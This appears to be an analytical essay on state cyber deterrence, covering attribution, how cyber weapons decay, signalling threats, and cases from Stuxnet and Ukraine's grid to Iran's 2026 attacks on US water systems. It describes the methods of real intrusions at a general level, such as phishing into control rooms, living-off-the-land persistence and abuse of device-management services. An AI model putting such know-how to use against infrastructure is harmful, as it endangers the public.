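Iran now detects more attacks but deters none of them. The example is sensitive to its numbers, since Iran starts only one percentage point above its threshold. If the original evidence had left it 95 per cent sure, the extra Saudi attacks might not have mattered. Still, the example shows that better detection can weaken deterrence when it produces ambiguous evidence. In the same model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, as does detecting attacks that the victim can trace to the right attacker.

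Strong evidence can also weaken deterrence by making ordinary evidence less convincing. If American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, they may begin to suspect a false alarm when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers but lacks that code. In the numerical version of this example, the chance that the United States retaliates in such a case falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

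In the model, a deceiver does best by imitating a state that attacks often and is easy to detect, identify and copy, because evidence against such a state is easy to believe. North Korea was a plausible state to imitate in the Olympic Destroyer attack because it had already been blamed for the Sony attack.

In this model, a cyber reserve could also weaken deterrence. Giving the victim a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, but giving it a less destructive one may not. A government that would have answered a devastating attack with air strikes might choose a cyberattack instead if it was unsure who was responsible, because a mistake would do less harm. Attackers would then have less to fear. The weaker weapon could still improve deterrence if the government would otherwise have done nothing.

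Baliga and colleagues find that a victim does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, but that it should sometimes retaliate less after ambiguous signals, so promising to retaliate after every suspicious signal is not a solution. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, therefore recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. But the victim in the model sees its evidence once and then decides, so the model does not capture how much a retaliator loses by waiting while its weapons are failing.

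### What the attacker wants may give it away

Blagden (2020) argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* that strategists exaggerate the problem of attribution. A state that uses a cyberattack to coerce another has to let the victim know what it wants. That demand reveals something the attacker values, which narrows the list of suspects, sometimes to the only state that would benefit.

Blagden further argues that if several states share the interest that the attack served, the victim can retaliate against that interest without knowing which of them attacked. Russia, for example, could threaten something that all NATO members value without knowing which member had attacked it. In his account, Iran did something similar after Stuxnet. It apparently retaliated against Israel through Hezbollah and Hamas, and against the United States and Saudi Arabia with cyberattacks on American finance and the oil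 company Saudi Aramco in 2012.

The first part of this argument is convincing for the attacks that matter most here. A state is unlikely to risk a crippling first strike unless it wants something from it, such as territory or freedom to act in a war. If its troops cross the border the same night, the attacker is obvious. Blagden adds that fewer states can carry out more severe attacks, and that victims are more determined to respond to them. NotPetya partly supports him, since Ukraine quickly accused Russia, with which it was already in conflict.

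The second part is harder to apply to a cyber reserve. Bombs and sanctions can be redirected from one suspect to another, but an implant in one country's power grid is useless against a different country. To punish an interest shared by three suspects, a state might need working weapons against all three. It would also punish at least one state that had done nothing, and could make a new enemy by doing so. Blagden accepts that retaliating against the innocent can backfire, though he thinks the stakes may sometimes justify it.

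An attacker can also fake a motive. Blagden imagines Russia attacking American forces in Asia in a way that seems to benefit China. He argues that China could prove its innocence by publicly giving up whatever it had apparently gained. The United States could then suspect the next most likely beneficiary. Consultations like this take time, and he notes that they are easiest when neither side would lose by letting the other move first.

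### Can the victim afford to wait?

Libicki's view that nobody can disarm a state's hackers seems to provide that time, but their weapons may fail while the victim investigates. Suppose a victim has ten weapons left after a first strike and needs five of them, as in the earlier calculations. The table gives the chance that it would still have enough on the day it could publicly accuse the attacker, if it took as long as governments did in the four cases:

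| Time to accusation | Mean life of 6.9 years | Mean life of 6 months | Mean life of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days (Sony) | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 46% |
| 75 days (Viasat) | over 99.9% | 92% | under 0.1% |
| 123 days (SolarWinds) | over 99.9% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 233 days (NotPetya) | over 99.9% | 12% | under 0.1% |

If the weapons last as long as BUSBY's exploits, Libicki's advice is sound even for an investigation as long as the NotPetya one. If they last six months on average, the victim can spend a few weeks investigating but not most of a year. If they last 30 days on average, even an investigation as fast as the Sony one takes too long. The six-month and 30-day lifetimes are guesses, and nobody has measured how quickly a reserve decays after a first strike.

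A victim could retaliate earlier on weaker evidence. Suppose investigators are 60 per cent sure of the culprit on the first day and expect to be 90 per cent sure after 30 days. Immediate retaliation has a 60 per cent chance of hitting the right state. If weapons last 30 days on average, waiting reduces that chance to about 26 per cent, because the weapons held in reserve will probably have stopped working. If they last six months, waiting raises it to about 90 per cent. But immediate retaliation also has a 40 per cent chance of hitting an innocent state, which is a large risk to take to keep a deterrent credible.

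The victim can rebuild only part of its reserve before it knows who attacked it. Its developers can prepare new exploits for widely used software, but they have to gain network access and build payloads for each particular target. If the victim breaks into every suspect's networks to do this work early, an innocent suspect may discover the intrusion and conclude that it is about to be attacked.

A victim that already has footholds in the likely suspects' networks can use them to identify the attacker as well as to retaliate. In January 2015 the New York Times reported that the NSA had penetrated North Korean networks years before the Sony attack, and that evidence from this operation had helped convince President Obama of North Korea's guilt. An aggressor that removes such footholds from its networks before it strikes may therefore deprive the victim of both evidence and weapons.

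## Can a retaliatory threat be kept in place and shown without being spoiled?

Footholds in a suspect's networks can help a victim only if the victim put them there before the attack. The suspect must know or guess that they exist to be deterred by them, but this gives it a reason to look for them. The owner of a cyber reserve therefore has to convince an enemy, without revealing what to repair, that it can do serious harm.

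### Why a navy can advertise its submarines

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that nuclear weapons deter partly because their owners can safely show them. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases. This did little to weaken the threat, because an enemy who knew all about a missile still had no reliable way to stop it. Most other weapons lose some of their value when an enemy learns about them, and a cyber weapon can lose all of it.

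A navy can deter enemies by publishing the number of its missile submarines and the range of their missiles, and still protect the submarines by hiding only their positions, which keep changing. Stefanick (2025) writes that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and that an enemy could spend enormous sums looking for them with very uncertain results. An implant, by contrast, stays on a machine that the enemy controls. If a state announces, even in general terms, that it has implants in the enemy's power grid, the enemy learns where to start looking.

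Submarines have not always been as safe as their owners thought. Long and Green argue that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts recognize. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) report that it tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success in the 1960s. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would build quieter boats. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. Before the leak, the Soviet Union had relied on a retaliatory force without knowing how exposed it was. A state whose implants the enemy has secretly found would be in the same position.

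### Too vague to believe or too exact to last

Gartzke and Lindsay call the difficulty a commitment problem. If the owner of a cyber weapon describes its threat exactly, the target can patch the vulnerability, but if it says only that it can turn off the lights, it could be bluffing. Japan faced a similar problem before Pearl Harbor, because any warning detailed enough to impress the United States would have led the Americans to disperse their fleet. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber weapons are much more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an adversary.

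They allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill may discourage serious attacks in general, even if it does little in a particular crisis. Some implants may also be hard to remove quickly, such as those in hardware that technicians can't easily reach. An owner could reveal such an implant during a crisis and still use it if the crisis was likely to end before the enemy could replace the hardware.

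Libicki's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), a RAND study for the Pentagon, looked for ways to display cyber weapons. In his view, a display should declare a capability, suggest when its owner might use it, and indicate that it would really hurt. The obvious method, which Harris (2013) quotes in *Hacking for Changing*, is to break into a system, "leave a calling card", and hope that the technicians who find it tell their leaders. According to the summary in Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, the intruder can do this repeatedly or through new flaws until the enemy accepts that it can't keep the intruder out. This partly solves the patching problem, because the enemy fears the intruder's ability to find another way in.

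But an intruder who can get into a system can't necessarily make it fail. Libicki thinks some leaders may not see the difference, in which case a break-in could be frightening enough. Others may believe they can disconnect their important systems when war comes. He calls brandishing "no panacea" and warns that it could backfire.

Libicki had become more doubtful about cyber threats by the time he wrote *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018). One reason is that leaders who are tempted to start a war tend to be optimists. Suppose a government would gain 40 from an attack. A retaliatory air raid would certainly make it lose 50, while a retaliatory cyberattack would have an even chance of making it lose 100 or nothing. The average loss is 50 in both cases, so either threat should deter it. But the government can much more easily persuade itself that the cyberattack would fail. If it puts the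 chance of success at only 30 per cent, it expects to lose 30 and attacks.

Libicki also argues that, in the long run, a cyber threat is worth no more to its owner than the enemy would have to spend to protect itself. If a blackout would cost the enemy $10 billion and manual controls would prevent it for $1 billion, a government that believes the threat should buy the controls. Libicki adds that governments can't always get private companies to make such investments. The investments also take time, so this limit matters less in a crisis than for a deterrent that must last decades.

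### What states have chosen to reveal

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) find that states are more likely to do so when the capability can be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to develop countermeasures.

Two cases from the early 1980s, which they described in their earlier article, show the difference. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. But the administration kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to disrupt the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses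 in that system fairly easily.

By these standards, a state should usually hide an exploit, because the software's maker can fix a revealed flaw quickly. The case for hiding it weakens as AI makes replacement exploits easier to find. Access to a particular control room is harder to replace, so a state can reveal its exploits more freely than that kind of access.

Green and Long also suggest showing what a weapon does while misleading the enemy about how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's later work in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends revealing a capability and hiding the technical data. The owner of the power-company weapon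 might show the enemy a picture of the company's control-room screens and leave false clues about how the intruders got in. This could protect the gateway exploit for a while, but it would not save an implant if the company replaced every computer in the control room.

### Sacrificing one weapon to advertise the rest

*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that a state give up one weapon to make the others believable. The state would privately send the enemy's leaders its demand and the details of a flaw they had not found in their systems. They would fix the flaw but would have to wonder what else the state had. Since exploits are expensive, giving one up would also show resolve, and giving up a more damaging one would signal a greater interest in the dispute. Because the message was private, the leaders could give in without the public learning of the threat.

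A state with only one exploit might give it up as a bluff, so Neuman and Poznansky go too far when they think the enemy could be reasonably sure that the remaining weapons are at least as damaging as the one it has seen. Suppose the enemy thinks the sender is equally likely to have a large arsenal or a single exploit. If a state with a large arsenal would give up an exploit 80 per cent of the time and a state with only one would do so 20 per cent of the time, an enemy that sees an exploit given up should raise its estimate of the chance of a large arsenal from 50 to 80 per cent. If both would do so equally often, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. A sender can also give up an exploit that it expects to lose to a patch next week, and because it loses almost nothing by doing so, the act is weak evidence of its resolve.

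The price of a real sacrifice depends on how long the other weapons last. Take the earlier example of a state that starts with ten weapons and needs five of them to work after a year, and suppose it gives up two at the start:

| Mean life of a weapon | Chance of five working if it keeps all ten | Chance if it gives up two |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 3.5 years | 98% | 89% |
| 1.4 years | 60% | 34% |

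A state with durable weapons loses little security by revealing one, while a state whose weapons expire quickly loses much of its remaining security. The figures also assume that revealing one weapon doesn't affect the other eight. Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that revealing one flaw may expose other weapons that depend on the same way in. They hope that tools built for particular targets will reduce this risk.

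Another proposal is to use weapons that the victim can easily trace. The head of US Cyber Command said the command was looking for such "loud" weapons, and *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox* (Goines 2017) later examined the idea. A victim of secret retaliation may not notice it or know who was responsible, and so may believe it got away with the original attack. Loud retaliation would avoid this and show other states what the United States could do and which targets it would defend.

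It would also give the victim code to study. Goines warns that the victim might find similarities to American spying tools and use them to expose covert operations elsewhere. He wants a working group of US agencies to put all the vulnerabilities and exploits the government holds in one database and set binding rules for their use. This could stop the military from using up a flaw that the intelligence agencies still need. But a thief could steal everything at once from a single database, a serious drawback after the Shadow Brokers leak.

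### Proving an exploit without showing it

Cryptographers have developed another way to make a threat believable. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that some message makes the gateway's software write outside the memory set aside for it. The owner of the exploit knows the message and wants to keep it secret. The proof works roughly as follows:

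1. Both sides agree on the exact version of the program and on what counts as a violation.
2. The owner runs the program on the secret message and records every step of the computation.
3. A compiler turns the rules of the computer and the definition of the violation into a large set of equations. A record satisfies them all only if the program could really have run that way and the violation occurred.
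4. The owner commits to the record in a hidden form that it can't change afterwards, then answers random challenges about the equations. Without a working message it would almost certainly fail, and its answers do not reveal the record.

In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues describe a compiler that can produce such proofs for widely used software. They demonstrated it on known flaws in old versions, including a memory flaw in the video software FFmpeg and Heartbleed, which let outsiders read the memory of servers running the OpenSSL encryption software. Proofs about large programs require a lot of computation, so the compiler simplifies the parts that do not depend on secret inputs. It also lets the owner give up a little secrecy to make the proof practical, by revealing selected information about which parts of the program ran.

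Matthew Green, the cryptographer who expects governments to run short of exploits, and several colleagues worked on a related system. It is described in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (2023) and handles programs for the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded equipment, without needing their source code. They tested it on puzzles from a hacking competition. Both projects show that the method works, but neither tried it on a secret exploit for a modern power station. No government is publicly known to have used such a proof as a threat.

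A proof of this kind would rule out one sort of bluff and leave an enemy with several other doubts:

| What the enemy needs to believe | What the proof shows |
|---|---|
| The flaw is real | Yes, in the agreed version of the program |
| The flaw affects the enemy's own systems | Only if they run that version in a vulnerable configuration, which the enemy can check |
| The owner can reach those systems | Nothing |
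| An attack would do serious damage | Nothing, unless the agreed violation includes the damage |
| The exploit will work on the day of retaliation | Nothing, since the flaw may be fixed after the proof |
| The owner would use it | Nothing |

The enemy would also learn for certain that a particular product has a serious flaw, and could search that product with AI, watch it closely or stop using it. The owner could make this harder by proving only that at least one product in a large group has such a flaw. Heath and Kolesnikov published a method in 2020 that can do something similar for fragments of code. If a thorough search cost $1 million per product, hiding the flaw among 100 products would raise the average cost of finding it from $1 million to about $50 million. A great power would pay that to protect its electricity, so this kind of proof might delay the enemy but would not protect the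 exploit indefinitely.

An attacker has no similar way to prove that it has access to a network. The obvious evidence is something only an intruder could know, such as a file from the control room, but showing it reveals which network the defender should search. The record of real footholds is therefore a better guide to what happens when a threat becomes known.

### Nitro Zeus

In February 2016 the New York Times described Nitro Zeus, an American plan for a cyberattack on Iran, drawing on the documentary *Zero Days* and interviews with officials. The attack would have disabled Iran's air defences, its communications and important parts of its power grid. At its height the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars. It included placing implants in Iranian networks. The government shelved the plan after the nuclear agreement of July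 2015. The newspaper did not report how long the implants had been in place or whether Iran had found any.

The plan was partly meant for retaliation. Officials said it gave President Obama options short of full-scale war if Iran lashed out at the United States or its allies. It also prepared for a conflict that might follow failed diplomacy, in which the United States could have struck first. Shutting down air defences is most useful to a state about to send aircraft.

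While Nitro Zeus was secret, it could reassure the president but could not deter Iran directly. Iran knew about Stuxnet, however, and in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a 2017 book on cyber conflict, Perkovich and Levite report that some observers think Stuxnet made Iran more willing to accept limits on its nuclear programme. On this view, the damage mattered less than the discovery that Iran could not keep its work secret. If that is right, an exposed intrusion can influence a government even after it can no longer be used as a weapon.

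The exposure of Nitro Zeus showed Iran which kinds of systems to search and confirmed how much damage the United States had been willing to prepare. But the exposure came after the agreement, so the case does not show whether revealing the plan during the crisis would have made Iran act more cautiously or only led it to protect its networks better.

### Implants in Russia's grid

The New York Times reported on 15 June 2019 that the United States was placing potentially crippling code inside Russia's electric grid more aggressively than before. American reconnaissance of the grid went back to at least 2012. Officials described the newer intrusions partly as a warning and partly as preparation for cyberattacks if a major conflict broke out. These intrusions came after Russian hackers had broken into American energy companies.

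The National Security Council told the newspaper that it had no security concerns about the details in the story. The newspaper suggested that the United States might have wanted Russia to notice some of the intrusions. If so, the signal would have roughly matched Libicki's proposal, with the story helping the calling card reach Russia's leaders. Readers learned the target country and the industry, but not the companies, the flaws or the number of implants.

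President Donald Trump spoiled the effect by saying the story was untrue and calling it "a virtual act of treason". Officials had told the newspaper that they were reluctant to brief him in detail because he might cancel the operations or discuss them with foreign officials. Russian leaders therefore had reason to believe the implants existed, but also to doubt that Trump would order their use. A Kremlin spokesman said the report pointed to a hypothetical possibility of cyberwar.

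Russia has not publicly shown that it found or removed the implants. If it searched its grid after the report, some of them are probably gone. There is also no good evidence that the implants deterred anything. Russia had never blacked out part of the American grid before 2019, so the absence of such an attack since then is weak evidence of deterrence.

### Volt Typhoon

The case of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, shows more clearly what happens after discovery, because the victims have published much of what they found. In May 2023 Microsoft said the group had been breaking into critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

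In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and their foreign partners reported older intrusions, saying that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The agencies said with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical processes by reaching the equipment that runs them. Many of these targets had little value for ordinary spying.

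The group lasted so long partly because it used little malware. It often broke in through flaws in internet-facing equipment, but then used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers, so its activity looked much like a system administrator's. Defenders therefore had to examine old records and replace credentials as well as patch the original flaws.

In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI also deleted malicious code from hundreds of routers in the United States, part of a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic. The devices were mostly obsolete, and restarting one without further precautions could let the code back in. By November 2024, researchers at SecurityScorecard were reporting that the group had begun to rebuild the network. Dragos later reported that intruders had spent more than 300 days inside the systems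 of one of the smaller victims, a public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

American officials have given different impressions of how well the removal is going. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, told Congress in January 2024 that her agency had probably found only a small part of what was there. In March 2025 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment still described the campaign as preparation for attacks during a crisis or conflict. That July, Kristina Walter of the NSA said at a conference that the group had wanted to stay hidden for a long time and had failed. These statements are compatible, since a campaign can fail to stay secret without losing all its footholds, and no one outside China can count how many remain.

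Exposure has clearly weakened the threat. China lost footholds it had kept for years, and other American utilities learned what to look for. But exposure also publicized what was left of the threat, and a victim's account may be the most convincing evidence that an attacker has access. A Chinese general who claimed to have access to American water systems might have been bluffing, whereas the American agencies had examined the evidence and had no obvious wish to make China look strong.

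China has publicly denied responsibility and accused the United States of inventing the story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The American delegation took the remarks as an admission and as a warning about US support for Taiwan. If that reading is correct, China used a discovered operation as a threat without naming any foothold that the Americans had missed.

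### A reserve or the start of an attack?

A government that finds an implant in its power grid may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Perkovich and Levite add a third possibility, that the intruder is sending a deterrent signal. They think the danger is greatest in a crisis between nuclear powers, when either side might mistake spying on its command or early-warning systems for the first step of an attack. Secrecy inside the intruder's government adds to the danger, because the officials managing the crisis may not know what their own spies have done.

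The choice of target gives some information about whether a state plans to strike first. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival plans to do so, and then finds implants in its air-defence network. If it would expect such implants from 80 per cent of states planning a first strike but only 20 per cent of others, the chance of a planned attack rises to about 31 per cent. In Schelling's game, this is well above the 10 per cent limit at which both sides attack when h, the advantage of surprise, is 0.9, but below the 50 per cent limit when h is 0.5.

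If the government finds the implants in an ordinary city's power grid, and both kinds of state are equally likely to put them there, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A state that wants its reserve to look retaliatory should therefore stay out of air defences, nuclear command systems, and the ports and railways that the enemy would need to move its army. A retaliator that wants to punish the enemy's society loses little by avoiding these targets, although the city's power lines may also supply a military base.

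Volt Typhoon's targets fit more than one purpose. An attack on communications in Guam would slow an American response to an invasion of Taiwan, which suggests that China would use its access there at the start of a war. Water systems in small towns have less military value, and threatening them looks more like an attempt to frighten the public. In their February 2024 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies said that China would consider such attacks if it thought a major conflict was imminent. They expected the attacks to be meant to deter US military action by causing panic, confusing decision-makers and delaying troops. By that assessment, China might strike first and still think of the strike as deterrence.

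Perkovich and Levite note that to clear up the doubt, the intruder would have to disclose what it had penetrated, or the defender would have to reveal that it had noticed the intrusion. An intruder that explains its implants will probably lose them, and a defender that asks about them can no longer watch them quietly or feed them false information. The intruder could instead promise to use its implants only in retaliation, but the defender could not verify the promise.

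## Would cyber retaliation hurt enough, and what happened when states tried it?

A threat of retaliation deters only if carrying it out would hurt enough. Wohlstetter's last requirement was that a weapon must destroy its target despite passive defences. He could estimate how many warheads it would take to destroy a city from their size, their accuracy and the strength of the city's shelters. A state that retaliates with a cyberattack on a power grid has to guess how far the blackout would spread, how quickly engineers would end it, and whether the enemy's leaders would give way before then.

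### Why the damage is hard to promise

Libicki suggests that the harm from a cyberattack is roughly proportional to the time the victim takes to restore its systems, which neither side may be able to predict. The owner of the power-company weapon may know that it can open the breakers at forty substations, but not how long the company's repair crews will take to restore power. By Libicki's rule, a two-day blackout does about 24 times as much harm as a two-hour one.

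Attacking many targets reduces the uncertainty only if the attacks succeed or fail independently. Libicki pointed out in 2009 that they often don't, because one unseen defence may stop a whole class of attacks. Suppose a retaliator attacks ten power companies, has a 70 per cent chance of blacking out each, and needs to black out at least five. If the attacks are independent, it has about a 95 per cent chance of success. If all ten succeed or fail together because they depend on the same hidden defence being absent, the chance falls to 70 per cent. The retaliator also has to favour damage that the enemy will notice, such as a blackout, which may be easier to reverse than quietly corrupted data.

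The enemy can also disconnect its networks. While Israel was bombing Iran in June 2025, the Iranian government cut off almost all public access to the global internet and gave cyberattacks as a reason. That week a pro-Israel group called Predatory Sparrow had disrupted a state-owned bank and destroyed about $90 million held by an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. Disconnecting also harms the country that does it, and Libicki notes that the harm grows every year as more of life moves online. Nor does it stop an implant already programmed to act on a timer.

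A retaliator may have no suitable weapon when it needs one. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) argues that attacks on the most valuable targets take the longest to prepare, so a state in a crisis has to rely on the access it already has. It quotes General Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, who said in January 2019 that his command's capabilities "rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years". His remark gives some support to the six-month lifetime guessed in earlier calculations, though he gave no data and may have meant tools in regular use.

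Even a painful attack may not change the enemy's policy. In 2009 Libicki compared cyberwar to a trade embargo, which few governments have yielded to, and noted that the people of Sarajevo held out through years of siege. A government can also direct public anger at power companies for their poor defences. Libicki thought that losing every computer network would temporarily set the American economy back only to about 1960. That estimate looks too optimistic now that hospitals, shops and banks have given up many of the paper systems they would need.

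### The case for severe damage

Borghard and Lonergan use Hurricane Sandy to estimate the worst case for a cyberattack. When Sandy struck the eastern United States in October 2012, more than 8.5 million people lost power, some for weeks. The storm killed 159 people in the country, about 50 of them because of the long outages. A cyberattack that caused an equal blackout might kill about as many people as those outages did, which is fewer than even a limited military operation could kill.

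They also wrote that there had been no reported deaths directly caused by a cyberattack. This has since become less clear. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a 2024 criminal cyberattack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result.

Those who expect much worse damage argue that a cyberattack could break equipment as well as switch it off. In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. In 2015, Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge University built on this idea with a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and 93 million people lose power. The cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

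Lloyd's designed the scenario to test insurers against an improbable disaster, so it does not show that any state could cause one. Borghard and Lonergan doubt that even the most capable states could keep inflicting serious damage on many important targets. A small chance of catastrophe can still deter, since a 5 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $50 billion. But a secure second strike is supposed to make unacceptable damage certain.

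### Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid are the best evidence of what a skilled state can do to such a system. But they were not retaliation, and the attackers had the advantage of months to prepare and a choice of date.

| Date | Target | Affected | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Three regional power companies | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
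| 17 December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use at the time | About an hour |
| 8 April 2022 | High-voltage substations | No customers, according to Ukrainian officials | None |
| 10 October 2022 | A substation, during missile strikes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The 2015 operation closely resembled the imaginary one at the power company. The intruders got into the office networks by email in the spring, stole passwords and worked their way to the control rooms. In December they opened breakers at about 30 substations, wiped operators' computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. They also ruined devices the companies used to control substations remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies restored power the same day but, as Borghard and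 Lonergan note, ran at limited capacity for some time after.

The 2016 attackers may have wanted to do far more damage than the short blackout they caused. Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that they had also tried to disable the protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a dangerous current can harm it. Operators hurrying to restore power might then have damaged the substation. This part of the attack failed because the malware sent its commands to the wrong addresses. If Slowik is right, the failure shows how a small mistake can ruin a weapon that nobody has been able to test on the real target.

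For the April 2022 attack, the intruders prepared Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 malware. They set it to open breakers on a Friday evening and added programs to wipe computers and slow the recovery. A Ukrainian official said that about two million people would have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Ukraine's emergency response team and the security firm ESET found the malware in time. According to a leaked early document, the attackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but officials dismissed the document as preliminary. By then Ukraine had faced more than six years of such attacks, and its defenders were on alert because of the invasion. A state retaliating with cyber weapons would usually face an enemy that was similarly prepared.

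Russia did cause another outage that October. Mandiant found that the attackers had used a substation's own control software to trip its breakers on the day Russia began a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian cities. The missiles did far more harm. By mid-November, more than ten million Ukrainians had no electricity, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky.

### What the Viasat attack did for Russia's army

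Russia's attack on the Viasat satellite network had a clear military purpose, since Ukraine's army was among the network's users. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, the attackers began sending commands that erased essential data in tens of thousands of modems. Viasat eventually shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running.

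The attack's military effect is uncertain. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. That September he said that people had misunderstood him, because the army relied mainly on other links and kept the satellite service as a backup. Ukraine had reason to play down the damage during a war, but its army went on coordinating the defence of Kyiv, so the attack did not cripple its command.

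### Iran's retaliation in 2012 and 2025

Iran is the closest test case for cyber retaliation, because other states have attacked it first and it has responded partly in cyberspace. On 15 August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The company said it had restored its main internal network within 11 days, but a former security adviser later said full recovery took about five months. Oil production ran on separate systems and continued throughout.

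It is not clear what Iran was retaliating for. Blagden treats Shamoon as retaliation for Stuxnet, but Libicki sees no specific Saudi provocation for it. A leaked NSA document from 2013 mentions another possible motive, a similar cyberattack on Iran's oil industry in April 2012. If Shamoon was retaliation for Stuxnet, it came two years after researchers discovered Stuxnet and hit Saudi Arabia, which had not taken part in that attack.

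In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran answered mainly with missiles fired at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. On 30 June, six days after the ceasefire, American agencies said they had seen no sign of a coordinated Iranian cyber campaign in the United States. Infobae's *Sin alto el fuego en el ciberespacio* (2026) cites Israel's national cyber directorate, which recorded about 1,600 cyber incidents in June 2025 and about 4,800 in June 2026. Defenders repelled the attempts on critical infrastructure, though attackers erased the data of several companies. The totals count incidents of every size, so they are a poor measure of damage, but the activity did not peak when Iran was under the heaviest pressure in 2025.

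### Iran's retaliation in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Eleven days later, hackers calling themselves Handala struck Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* reports that they wiped nearly 80,000 Windows devices. Cybersecurity Dive explains that they did this by abusing Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' computers. They therefore did not need to build a payload for each machine, and Stryker said it had found no sign of malware.

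The attack seriously damaged one company, Stryker, which could not take orders, ship goods or run its factories normally until the first week of April, according to Healthcare Dive. Some emergency crews in Maryland lost the system that sends patients' heart readings to hospitals. The attack had a material effect on Stryker's first-quarter results, but MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the company kept its forecast of 8 to 9.5 per cent sales growth for the year.

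Handala described the attack as revenge for the bombing of an Iranian school on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people. It said it had stolen 50 terabytes of data from Stryker, but that figure comes only from the attackers. It also claimed to have attacked the payments company Verifone, which denied any disruption, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb.

The war also tested Libicki's view that nobody can disarm a state's hackers. Israel destroyed a compound in Tehran that Western intelligence considered the centre of the Revolutionary Guards' hacking operations, and an earlier attack had killed the deputy intelligence minister who directed Handala. According to The Cipher Brief, the operations continued, partly over Starlink satellite connections after Iran's own networks deteriorated. Iran therefore kept the ability to retaliate despite a much heavier attack than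 the one on Hamas's hackers in 2019. Its surviving capability could disrupt a large company for several weeks, but that is far less than unacceptable damage to the United States.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* that officials expected the hacking to continue after a preliminary peace deal reached in June. Between 26 and 28 July, attackers disrupted water systems in at least seven American states. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running it by hand, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Robert Lee of Dragos told NPR that he could not recall so many targets having their operations affected at once. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) bases its higher count on unnamed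 sources.

As of 20 August, officials suspected Iran of the attacks but had not confirmed its role, according to Jones (2026) in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, treats the attacks as Iranian and says they took months to prepare.

Two weeks after the water attacks, Iran threatened hacks and cuts to global internet connections if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that the water attacks appeared to be a "shot across the bow" from Iran. If Iran was responsible, the attacks made its threat more believable by showing a little of what it could do, much as Libicki's work on brandishing proposed. But the June deal gave the United States a separate reason for restraint, so a pause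 in the bombing would not prove that the threat worked.

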